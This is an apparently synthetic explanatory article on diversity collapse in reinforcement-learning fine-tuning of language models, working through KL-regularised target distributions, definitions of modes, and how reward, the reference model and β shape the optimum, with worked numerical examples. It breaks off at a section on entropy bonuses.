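# Is the optimal target distribution multimodal? Telling a diversity loss caused by the training objective from one caused by the optimiser

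## The objective, the optimiser and two explanations for lost diversity

Diversity collapse is a large fall in the variety of answers that a language model gives to the same prompt. It often appears when developers fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning. In these methods, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual symptom in models trained on reasoning tasks: accuracy on a single attempt goes up, while the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds often goes down.

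There are two possible explanations for a model losing variety during training. Every training run has an objective, a formula that gives each possible model a score. The highest-scoring model may concentrate on one kind of answer, in which case perfect training would have lost the variety too. Or the highest-scoring model may be varied, but the training procedure never reaches it. The finished model's outputs look the same either way, so telling the explanations apart requires knowing what model perfect training would have produced. For the most widely used objective, a short formula describes that model.

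### The pieces of a training run

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and generates text by sampling from that distribution. The policy, π, is the model being trained, and π(y) is the probability it assigns to answer y. The notation omits the prompt because what follows applies to one prompt at a time. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually a copy of the checkpoint where training began, and training penalises the policy for moving away from it. The reward, R(y), is the score that answer y receives.

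The source of the reward depends on the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from people's comparisons which answers they prefer, and its output is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Typical checks compare the number at the end of a solution with the known result or run the submitted code against unit tests (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

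Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), developed by DeepSeek, is a common RLVR algorithm. It draws a group of answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. A clipping rule stops the update for an answer once its probability has moved past a set margin in the intended direction.

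Most of the evidence for lost diversity is reported as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the starting model solves a hard problem on 5% of attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If training cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that chance drops to about 6%. But pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, because it does not necessarily fall when a model that can solve a problem by two good methods stops using one of them.

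### The regularised objective and a small example

Maximising reward alone can drive a model into repetitive or broken text, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation E runs over answers that the policy itself produces. The regularisation strength, β, sets the price of moving away: a large β holds the policy near the reference model, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

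KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log( P(y)/Q(y) )

KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because the sum is weighted by P. When a policy π approaches a target distribution, KL(π‖target) is called the reverse KL and KL(target‖π) the forward KL. Reverse KL grows when the policy often produces answers that are rare under the target, while forward KL grows when the policy rarely produces answers that are common under the target.

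Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are both correct but use different methods, and C is wrong. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, and a checker gives them rewards of 1, 1 and 0. A GRPO group of eight might contain five As, one B and two Cs. The mean reward is then 0.75, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one gets about −1.73. The B gets the same advantage as each A, but the five As together get five times as much.

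### What perfect training would produce

Both terms of J are averages over the policy's answers, so they fit under one expectation:

J(π) = E[ R(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

Rewriting R(y) as β·log exp(R(y)/β) lets the logarithms combine:

J(π) = −β·E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)) ) ]

The inner denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all answers. It sums to some other number, Z. Dividing by Z gives the target distribution:

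π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* back into the formula leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the unique maximiser, with a score of β·log Z. Subtracting one score from the other gives the identity on which most of the diagnosis rests:

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*)

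*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result for any reward with an upper bound and any β above zero. *GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the gap formula for right-or-wrong rewards and uses it to choose which answers to train on.

In the example, with β set to 0.1, the target looks like this:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Target probability |
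|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.15 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.00002 |

Perfect training would all but remove the wrong answer and leave A and B in their original ratio of four to one.

The identity expresses how badly a run optimised as a distance from the target, which is useful because the score can change very little when a policy loses diversity. In the example, the untrained reference model scores 0.750, the target scores 0.971, and a policy that always answers A scores 0.949. A run can therefore lose B completely and still achieve nine tenths of the available improvement. With β at 0.001, the same collapse would lower the score by about 0.0002, too little to notice on a training curve. The KL divergence from the target, though, is 0.22 in both cases. Dymetman shows that this holds generally. For two policies that never answer wrongly, the difference in J vanishes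 as β shrinks, while the difference in their divergence from the target approaches a constant.

### Does reverse KL cause the collapse?

For the policy that always answers A, reverse KL to the target is 0.22, and forward KL is infinite because B has probability 0.20 under the target and zero under the policy. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" because of this kind of contrast. A policy that minimises reverse KL can settle on one mode (a group of equivalent answers with substantial probability) and ignore the others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the common argument that methods which minimise reverse KL are therefore susceptible to collapse.

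This argument is incomplete. The only minimum of KL(π‖π*) is at π*, which includes B, so a policy that reaches it loses nothing the target contained. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two fits. Minimising reverse KL gives the mode-seeking result when the fitted distribution is a single bell curve. If the distribution can instead set each outcome's probability separately, minimising KL in either direction closely recovers the target. The direction matters when the policy cannot reach the target or stops short of it.

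Real language models may well be in that position. Dymetman argues that the network usually cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, and gives a toy case with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate policy spreads its probability almost ideally over the correct answers and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is right 98% of the time. Once β is small enough, the concentrated policy scores higher, even though the true optimum is a varied distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the optimum, but how close a large network comes to it has to be tested, and their small simulations cannot settle that.

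Two KL terms are also easy to confuse. The penalty in the objective measures the distance from the policy to the reference model, while the KL term in the gap identity measures the distance from the policy to the target. Reversing the direction of the penalty changes the target, but it does not turn training into a forward-KL fit to the original one.

### The Bayesian reading and the question it left open

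Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave an early and clear account of the difference between choosing a target distribution and approximating it. They read the target π* as a Bayesian posterior, a prior belief revised in the light of evidence, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence. Training then becomes variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior among those a network can represent. A run can therefore fail because someone specified the wrong target, which is a modelling problem, or because training approximated the target poorly, which is an inference problem.

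Korbak and colleagues also thought the penalty explained why fine-tuned models keep their fluency and diversity. Without it, they argue, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, even with perfect exploration. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula but are much more pessimistic. They conclude that, for commonly used settings, the objective often has no diverse solution, even with unlimited compute and perfect optimisation.

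The two papers agree on the mathematics. When β is above zero, the target keeps every answer the reference model could give, but possibly at a probability too small to notice. That probability depends on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β together. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that when the reward gap is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. Korbak and colleagues showed that the penalty can preserve variety, which doesn't establish that it does so at the strengths people use.

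A narrow target may not be a fault. If one answer really is the best, there is a decent case that the model should give it every time, and that a developer who wants ten different answers should write variety into the reward. Korbak and colleagues disagree, even for a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. They point out that a model with a full distribution can express its uncertainty, and that methods that combine many sampled solutions do better than taking the single most likely output. We can find the cause of a particular diversity loss without settling this dispute.

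### Objective-driven, optimiser-driven or undetermined

The optimiser, in the sense that matters here, is everything between the stated objective and the final weights. It includes the range of distributions the network can represent, the noise in the gradient estimates, the sampling, the clipping, the step size and the moment when the run stops. With that in place the two explanations have exact definitions:

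- A collapse is objective-driven if the target is as narrow as the trained model.
- A collapse is optimiser-driven if the trained model is narrower than the target.

Suppose the trained policy in the example gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. The target gives B 20% of the time, so the optimiser caused the loss of diversity. Now suppose the only change is that a learned reward model scores B at 0.6 instead of the checker's 1, with β still at 0.1. The target then gives A about 99.5% of the time and B less than 0.5%. The same trained policy is now slightly more varied than its target, so the objective caused the whole loss. The policy's outputs are the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

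The objective and the optimiser can both reduce diversity in the same run. If B's probability falls from 0.15 in the reference model to 0.08 in the target and 0.01 in the trained policy, each accounts for 0.07 of the loss. Stopping a run early can also leave the policy wider than a narrow target. Its measured diversity then looks good, but would fall sharply with further training.

Neither definition covers an objective with many equally good solutions. If β is zero in the example, J is the probability of a correct answer. Always answering A scores 1, as does always answering B or any mixture of the two, so the trained model has no single target to match. Lochab and colleagues prove that a fully collapsed policy and one that spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers are equally optimal here. The training dynamics determine which one results, so any loss of diversity is undetermined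 by the objective. Any β above zero breaks the tie, and as β shrinks towards zero the target in the example approaches 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B.

Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty as their runs grew longer. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1.

Researchers do not all draw the line between objective and optimiser in the same place. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) blame the objective in the title of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, but their argument is based on the learning dynamics. They show that, under idealised updates, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. This describes how a policy changes during training, whereas objective-driven collapse is defined only by the optimal policy. When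 rewards are unequal and there is no penalty, the two accounts agree because the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward outcome. With a penalty they can differ, and then one has to compute the target distribution.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Better optimisation, meaning anything that brings the policy closer to the maximum of J, shrinks KL(π‖π*). If the target π* is varied, optimising far enough restores the missing answers, so it makes sense to use more samples per prompt or reduce gradient noise. If the target is narrow, the same changes move the policy closer to a distribution with almost no B in it, and diversity falls further. In that case, a team should change the reward, the reference model or β instead.

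When solutions are tied, better optimisation need not increase or reduce diversity, since the collapsed policy may already be optimal. The objective needs a rule for dividing probability among the tied solutions. A KL penalty favours the reference model's proportions. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven shares among the correct answers, which would pull A and B towards equal probability. A developer has to decide which distribution they want before running the optimiser.

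## What counts as a separate peak in a distribution over text

In the three-answer example, A and B each stood for a whole method. A real model can write one method in thousands of ways, and each wording is a separate string with its own probability. The number of peaks in the target distribution depends on which strings count as the same solution.

### High probability, local peaks and effective numbers

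GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a target multimodal if all high-reward samples have a high probability. This works in their small simulations, where a single output can have a tenth of the total probability, but no single long text is that probable. If a model gives each token in a 300-token solution a probability of 0.9, the whole string has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Taken literally, the definition would rule out a multimodal target for almost any reasoning task. GX-Chen and colleagues mostly use the ratio between two samples' probabilities, which avoids the problem of absolute size but still compares individual strings.

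A mode is usually defined in statistics as a local maximum, an outcome more probable than its neighbours. For discrete outcomes, the analyst has to choose what counts as a neighbour. Montúfar and Rauh (2015), in *Mode Poset Probability Polytopes*, suggest that two strings of the same length are neighbours if they differ in exactly one position. Under that definition, a distribution can have a very large number of peaks. *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?* (2012) gives a maximum of 2^(n−1) for binary strings of length n, which is 524,288 when n = 20. Distributions over text would probably have many peaks too, because changing one token in a correct solution often produces a typo or a wrong equation, so a great many fluent solutions would be separate peaks. The number of peaks also doesn't show how much probability each one holds.

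A more useful quantity is the effective number of modes:

N_eff = exp( −Σ p(m)·log p(m) )

The sum runs over modes, and p(m) is the total probability of mode m. The measure gives the number of equally likely modes that would have the same entropy as p. Two modes at 50% each give 2, a split of 80 to 20 gives 1.65, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 1.06. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses this measure, under the name Hill–Shannon diversity, for groups of claims that share a meaning.

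The effective number does not depend on whether a mode is correct. In the earlier example, it falls from 2.55 for the reference model to 1.65 for the target, although only the wrong answer was lost. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise entropy measures in general for mixing varied errors with varied correct answers. Their replacement counts only correct answers but, as they point out, still depends on how often the model is right. Rescaling the correct modes so that their shares sum to 1 removes that dependence, and the effective number is then 1.65 for both the reference model and the target.

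It therefore makes sense to read GX-Chen and colleagues' definition as being about groups, so that a target is multimodal if every high-reward mode has a high probability. The effective number over correct modes measures how evenly the target divides probability among those modes.

### String mass and mode mass

A mode's probability under the target is the sum over its members:

π*(M) = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z, for all y in M

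If every member earns the same reward, R_M, this simplifies to π_ref(M)·exp(R_M/β)/Z. The result depends on the group's total reference probability, and the probability of its most likely string can be a very poor estimate of that total.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used the same kind of sum to measure the uncertainty in a model's answers. In their hypothetical example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94 over strings but only 0.33 over meanings, because the two Paris answers count as one meaning with 90% of the probability.

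To see how far the two levels can differ, suppose method A in the running example has 1,000 equally likely wordings and method B has three. The other numbers, including β = 0.1, stay the same.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wordings | 1,000 | 3 |
| Reference probability of each wording | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| Target probability of each wording | 0.0008 | 0.067 |
| Target probability of the method | 0.80 | 0.20 |

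Each B string is 83 times as probable as any A string, so the target looks concentrated on B if we compare single strings. But method A has four fifths of the probability when we add up all the strings that use it.

Whether we count strings or methods can also change the conclusion about a trained policy. A policy that has lost B completely and spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 wordings of A has an effective number of strings of 1,000. The target's is about 516, so by strings the policy is more varied than its target. Its effective number of methods is 1, against the target's 1.65, so by methods the optimiser has caused a collapse.

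The KL divergence in the gap identity is a divergence over strings. It splits into two parts:

KL over strings = KL over modes + average KL within modes

The average weights each mode by its probability under the policy. Losing B still lowers the objective by only 0.022. By contrast, a policy that keeps the methods at 80 to 20 but always writes each one in the same words has a divergence of 5.7 from the target. Its score is 0.57 below the maximum, which is worse than the untrained model's. The objective here penalises lost wordings far more than a lost method, so a large gap in J is not enough on its own to show that a mode has disappeared.

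Finding the model's most probable output doesn't help either. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) cites a 2019 translation study by Stahlberg and Byrne in which that output was the empty string for 51.8% of inputs. Probability is divided among many good translations, so each one can be less probable than the empty string. *MAP's not dead yet* found the problem to be worse for open-ended prompts, where people most want variety.

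### Grouping by final answer, meaning or similarity

Checkers for mathematics already extract the final answer, so grouping responses by it takes almost no extra work. This grouping suits prompts with several acceptable answers, such as a request for any prime number above 100. On a problem with one right answer, however, it puts every correct solution into a single mode. The target can then have only one high-reward mode, whatever the reward and β, and no run can lose variety among correct answers.

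Grouping texts by meaning requires a way to compare them. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. Their automatic classifier was right on 92.7% of hand-labelled cases from one question-answering dataset and 95.5% from another. But in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found that implication classifiers gave two correct answers an average similarity of only 0.29 when their lengths differed greatly. General-purpose text embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers, gave contradictory answers an average similarity as high as 0.91.

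Hoche and colleagues trained a better model for comparing answers by assuming that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable for questions about capital cities, but it would merge different methods of solving a mathematical problem, which are the modes whose loss is in question.

Some researchers measure diversity without sorting answers into groups. To compute the Vendi Score, they divide a table of similarities between n answers by n and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score runs from 1 for identical answers to n for completely dissimilar ones, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes it as an "effective number of modes". But it depends on the similarity measure, just as a count of groups depends on how the groups are drawn. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) applied both methods to the same 73 websites.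 A version of the Vendi Score gave 12.0 distinct designs, while sorting the sites into six types, with each leftover site counted separately, gave 6.0 or 8.0 depending on the formula.

### Grouping by how answers move together

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* defines a strategy without any reference to meaning, and builds its theorem about collapse onto one strategy on that definition. For each sampled answer i, it takes the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, U_i. A small training step on answer j changes the log-probability of answer i by approximately

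η·A_j·K_ij, where K_ij = U_i·U_j

Here η is the learning rate and A_j is the advantage of answer j. If K_ij is positive, reinforcing j also reinforces i, but if K_ij is near zero, training on one answer has little effect on the other.

Two answers are neighbours if their K is positive and their responses to a step on any answer in the sample never differ by more than a fraction ε of the largest K in the sample. Answers with exactly the same set of neighbours form one strategy. The sets must match exactly because answer 1 can resemble 2, and 2 can resemble 3, without 1 resembling 3. This condition is strict enough that each answer in that chain becomes its own strategy, since no two of them have the same set of neighbours.

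The resulting groups seem to correspond to distinctions a person would recognise. The researchers had a language model label the method in each correct solution to problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With ε at 0.05, the strategies corresponded to the labelled methods, and pairs that shared a method had much higher K than pairs that did not. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern using a signal from the model's output layer that takes less compute. In a comparison covering only six problems, correct solutions had an average similarity to an expert's solution of 0.45 when they used the same method and 0.13 when they used a different one.

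Gradient groups are a natural choice for studying training dynamics, but they are more awkward for deciding whether a method has disappeared, because they depend on ε, on which answers are in the sample, and on the model's current weights. As the weights change, two solutions can share a group at one checkpoint and be in different groups at the next. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* avoids this by fixing the groups before training starts, then tracks each group's total probability.

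### Wording and method in mathematics

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, give the best evidence on how much the choice of grouping matters in practice. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or point of view, such as coordinate versus classical geometry.

Seventeen annotators applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions, with two labels per pair, and agreed on 80% of them. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so people find some of these boundaries hard to draw. GPT-5.2, used as an automatic judge, matched the final human labels 85% of the time. It disagreed with them on two of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed.

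Standard measures such as word overlap and embedding distance did much worse. When solutions with the same approach were worded differently, they scored as further apart than solutions with different approaches. Correct solutions to the same problem also share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and routine set-up, which hides the differences in approach.

Lee and colleagues then trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems for 100 steps. They measured approach coverage on 150 problems known to allow at least three approaches. Approach coverage is the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions. If the number of correct solutions were not fixed, a more accurate model would have more chances to show a new approach.

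| Model with 3 billion parameters | Coverage, GPT-5.2 as judge | Coverage, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.302 | 2.129 |
| After GRPO | 1.786 | 1.791 |
| After DIVER, rewarding varied wording | 1.519 | 1.756 |

DIVER is a training method that rewards variety, here through a bonus for correct answers whose text differs from the others in the group. Its text diversity rose between steps 25 and 100, but 80.6% of the gain came from pairs of answers that worded the same approach differently. Training reduced coverage according to both judges, and the fall under GRPO persisted across three training seeds. It is much less clear that DIVER does worse than plain GRPO, because the gap nearly disappears when Claude is the judge.

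Pass@32 would have missed the loss. On a separate set of olympiad problems it rose from 60.3% to 64.4% under GRPO.

With equal rewards for correct answers, the target has the same coverage as the untrained model, 2.302. After GRPO training, coverage fell to 1.786. Lee and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.001, and if their code optimised the stated objective, the optimiser caused the fall. The same run would show no loss if outputs were grouped by final answer.

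### Fixing the partition before the test

In other work too, whether diversity rises or falls depends on how outputs are grouped. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference tuning makes programs less varied in their wording and syntax but increases the number of semantically distinct valid programs, mostly because more of the programs work. Someone who chose the grouping after seeing such results could report either a loss or a gain in diversity.

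The partition, the rule that assigns each answer to a mode, must be fixed before the policy is compared with its target, and it must be the same for the reference model, the target and the policy. For mathematics, the best default is probably to label each answer by its solution approach, using a judge whose labels have been checked against human labels. A second judge is worth adding when the differences are small.

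Merging modes can never increase the KL divergence between policy and target, so a policy that is far from its target under a coarse partition is at least as far under any finer one. But a gap measured between individual strings may reflect only a difference in wording. A coarse partition, such as grouping by final answer, can hide the loss of a solution method.

The judge used to partition the outputs should also not be used in the training reward. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for variety as measured by a Qwen judge. Over the run, coverage fell by 18% according to that judge, but by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

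## How reward, reference model and regularisation strength shape the target

With a partition fixed, the next step is to work out how the target divides its probability among the modes. The formula for π* contains the constant Z, a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute that sum for a language model. Comparing two answers avoids it, because dividing one target probability by the other cancels Z:

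log[ π*(y1)/π*(y2) ] = log[ π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2) ] + ( R(y1) − R(y2) )/β

GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their argument on this formula. It uses two log-probabilities from the reference model and two rewards, so a developer can apply it before training starts. In the running example, with β at 0.1, comparing A with B gives a log ratio of 1.39 + 0, or four to one. Comparing A with C gives a log ratio of 0.88 + 10, or about 53,000 to one.

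The same formula works for whole modes, with a mode's total reference probability in place of π_ref(y). If rewards vary within a mode, the mode's effective reward is β times the log of the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers in that mode. At small β, the highest-reward answers contribute almost all of that average.

β works as an exchange rate between reward and reference probability. A reward advantage of 2.3β makes up for being ten times less likely under the reference model. A β of 0.001 therefore means little until we know the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten changes the target exactly as much as dividing β by ten. A checker puts right and wrong answers 1 apart. In a chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues that used a learned reward model, the average score rose from 10.94 to 15.56 under one standard algorithm, so the gaps between answers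 probably ran to whole points. The same β is a much weaker restraint there.

### Equal reference probability, different rewards

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, the ratio between them under the target is exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. The exponential makes this very sensitive to β:

| β | Odds on the better answer when the gap is 0.1 | Largest gap that leaves the worse answer 10% of the pair's probability |
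|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 to 1 | 0.0022 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used regularisation strength. At that strength, two answers that are equally likely under the reference model both get substantial probability in the target distribution only if their rewards differ by no more than about 0.002.

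They also trained a small policy to check that optimisation reaches the target. The policy chose among 100 possible outputs, started from equal probabilities, and took 3,000 gradient steps with 32 samples each. At low β it collapsed onto the output with the highest reward. At high β it covered the good outputs better, though still imperfectly, but also gave more probability to bad ones.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite from the same target formula: that the policy cannot collapse, because the optimum assigns nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could give. But the worse answer in the last row of the table has a probability of only about 4 × 10^−44, so nobody who samples from the model will ever see it.

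### Equal rewards, different reference probabilities

When two answers earn the same reward, the second term of the formula disappears, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested this case, with one correct output that was 15 times as likely as another under the reference model. It was still 15 times as likely after training. They repeated the test with β between 0.0001 and 0.25, and the policy never gave the less likely output the higher probability.

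The result extends from pairs to the whole set of correct answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. Rescaling the correct answers so that they sum to 1 removes that factor:

π*(y | correct) = π_ref(y | correct)

So the target inherits its distribution over correct answers from the reference model. If that distribution is narrow, the target's is equally narrow, but the objective cannot narrow it any further. In the running example:

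| β | A | B | C | A's share of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00002 | 0.80 |

β only decides how often the target is right. If the reference model is right with probability p, then the target is right with probability

p·exp(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p·exp(1/β) )

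Dymetman uses this formula to show that β alone does not determine the target's accuracy. A target that is right 90% of the time needs a β of 0.23 if the reference model succeeds on 10% of attempts, and 0.45 if it succeeds on half. Dymetman would rather have developers specify the success rate they want and derive β from it. Even within a single run, one β implies a different target accuracy on every prompt.

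The formula implies two limits that help with diagnosis. First, the target's success rate on a prompt, and therefore its pass@k for every k, is at least as high as the reference model's. If a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards has a lower pass@k than its starting checkpoint on the prompts it trained on, the objective's target does not explain the drop. Second, Dymetman shows that the target's KL divergence from the reference model never exceeds −log p, the smallest divergence possible for a policy that is always right. In the example, this limit is 0.29. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.51, which is higher than the target's at any value of β.

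When correct answers have equal rewards, the target can still make a rare one more likely than it was under the reference model. B's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.20. On a problem that the reference model solves 2% of the time, a low-β target makes every correct answer, however rare, almost 50 times as likely as before. GX-Chen and colleagues say that training in the equal-reward case "never promotes a low support answer", meaning one the reference model rarely gives, but this is true only of the answer's probability relative to other correct answers.

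### When both differ

If the better answer is also the less familiar one, the two terms pull in opposite directions. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the β at which the two answers are equally likely:

β = ( R(y2) − R(y1) ) / ( log π_ref(y1) − log π_ref(y2) )

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the familiar mode had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05. The unfamiliar mode had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The crossover should therefore come at 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. They trained policies at five values of β, and the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted. The formula gives these odds for the same five values:

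| β | Odds under the target |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.8 to 1 for the familiar mode |
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 for the familiar mode |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the familiar mode |
| 0.10 | 1.8 to 1 for the higher-reward mode |
| 0.01 | 11 billion to 1 for the higher-reward mode |

A developer doesn't have to set β exactly at the crossover. Each of these two modes keeps at least a tenth of the pair's probability as long as β is above 0.061. But a larger β also leaves more probability on bad answers.

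Tuning β is a poor way to get an even target once there are more than two good modes. A single β makes three modes equally likely only if their log-probabilities under the reference model fall linearly as their rewards rise, which would be a coincidence. If the higher-reward mode of a pair is also more likely under the reference model, no positive β makes the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, instead changes the rewards so that all the good modes are equally likely under the target.

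### Penalising with forward KL

The penalty so far has been KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse direction. Some developers turn it round in the hope of preserving diversity:

J_fwd(π) = E[R(y)] − β·KL(π_ref‖π)

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot change the score. This means that R(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) must have the same value for every answer. Call that value Λ and solve for π:

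π*_fwd(y) = β·π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Λ is the only value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, had already derived a target of this form while analysing the game-playing program AlphaZero. They also showed that Λ is at most β above the highest reward, so a computer can find it quickly by repeatedly halving that interval.

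When two answers have equal rewards, their denominators match, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. This is also true under the usual penalty. In the running example with β at 0.1, Λ is about 1.077 and the target gives A 0.78, B 0.20 and C 0.02. The ratio of A to B is still four to one, but C, the wrong answer, has over a thousand times as much probability as it does under the usual penalty.

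The two penalties differ more when rewards are graded. Suppose again that a reward model scores B at 0.6 instead of 1. B then gets 3.2% of the target's probability under the forward-KL penalty and 0.5% under the reverse-KL penalty. Lowering β to 0.001 cuts B to about 0.04% under the forward penalty and to less than 10^−170 under the reverse one, because B's probability falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse one. At that β, B would probably not appear in 64 samples under either penalty, and it would appear in 10,000 samples only under the forward one.

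Training with a forward-KL penalty is not the same as fitting a target by forward KL. A forward-KL fit is supervised fine-tuning on samples drawn from the target. The gradient of J_fwd instead combines a reward part, which averages over the policy's own answers, with a penalty part, which is supervised fine-tuning on samples from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed target has a forward-KL gradient equal to this sum unless the reward is constant. Solving for such a target gives an expression that contains the policy itself.

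The difference matters most once a mode has nearly disappeared. If the policy no longer produces B, the reward part doesn't push it towards B, however well B scores. The penalty part raises B's probability again, but it also raises the probability of wrong answers, according to how common they were in the reference model.

Methods such as STaR and RAFT, which sample answers and fine-tune on the high-scoring ones, are closer to a real forward-KL fit, as GX-Chen and colleagues suggest.

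### Where the mode-seeking intuition comes from

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, connect falling pass@k to the field's focus on reverse KL. This connection draws on the intuition that reverse KL is mode-seeking, which comes from models too simple for their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through this case. The forward-KL fit centres on the average of the two peaks and stretches to cover both. Reverse KL has a local optimum near each peak, where the curve matches that peak's width and misses the other peak. Neither fit is good, because one bell curve cannot have two peaks.

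Whether this applies to language models depends on how restricted they are. Dymetman built a case small enough to solve exactly. Each answer is three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and is correct if the first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before, so it cannot learn the rule directly. The reference model, filtered to its correct answers, has an effective number of answers of about 7.4. With β at 0.2, the best-scoring policy Dymetman found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. With β at 0.1, the best-scoring policy found put 97% on just one of those three. The target contains all nine correct sequences at both settings.

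Dymetman points out that the same restricted family contains policies much closer to the filtered reference model, but the one that forward KL selects is right only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the untrained model. Policies in this family can be accurate or varied but not both, and reverse KL with a small β favours accuracy. The example shows what a restriction can do, but not how restricted real models are, since a large transformer can learn to match a first and last token.

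A follow-up by Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, which made the target exactly representable, and trained it with exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. The policy still collapsed when β was small. The steep early gain from being correct pushed the policy to a nearly deterministic solution before it came close to the target. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. So a policy can miss a varied target even without a restricted model or noisy sampling.

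### Entropy bonuses

Developers can also reward variety directly by adding the policy's entropy, H(π), to the objective with a weight η:

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + η·H(π)

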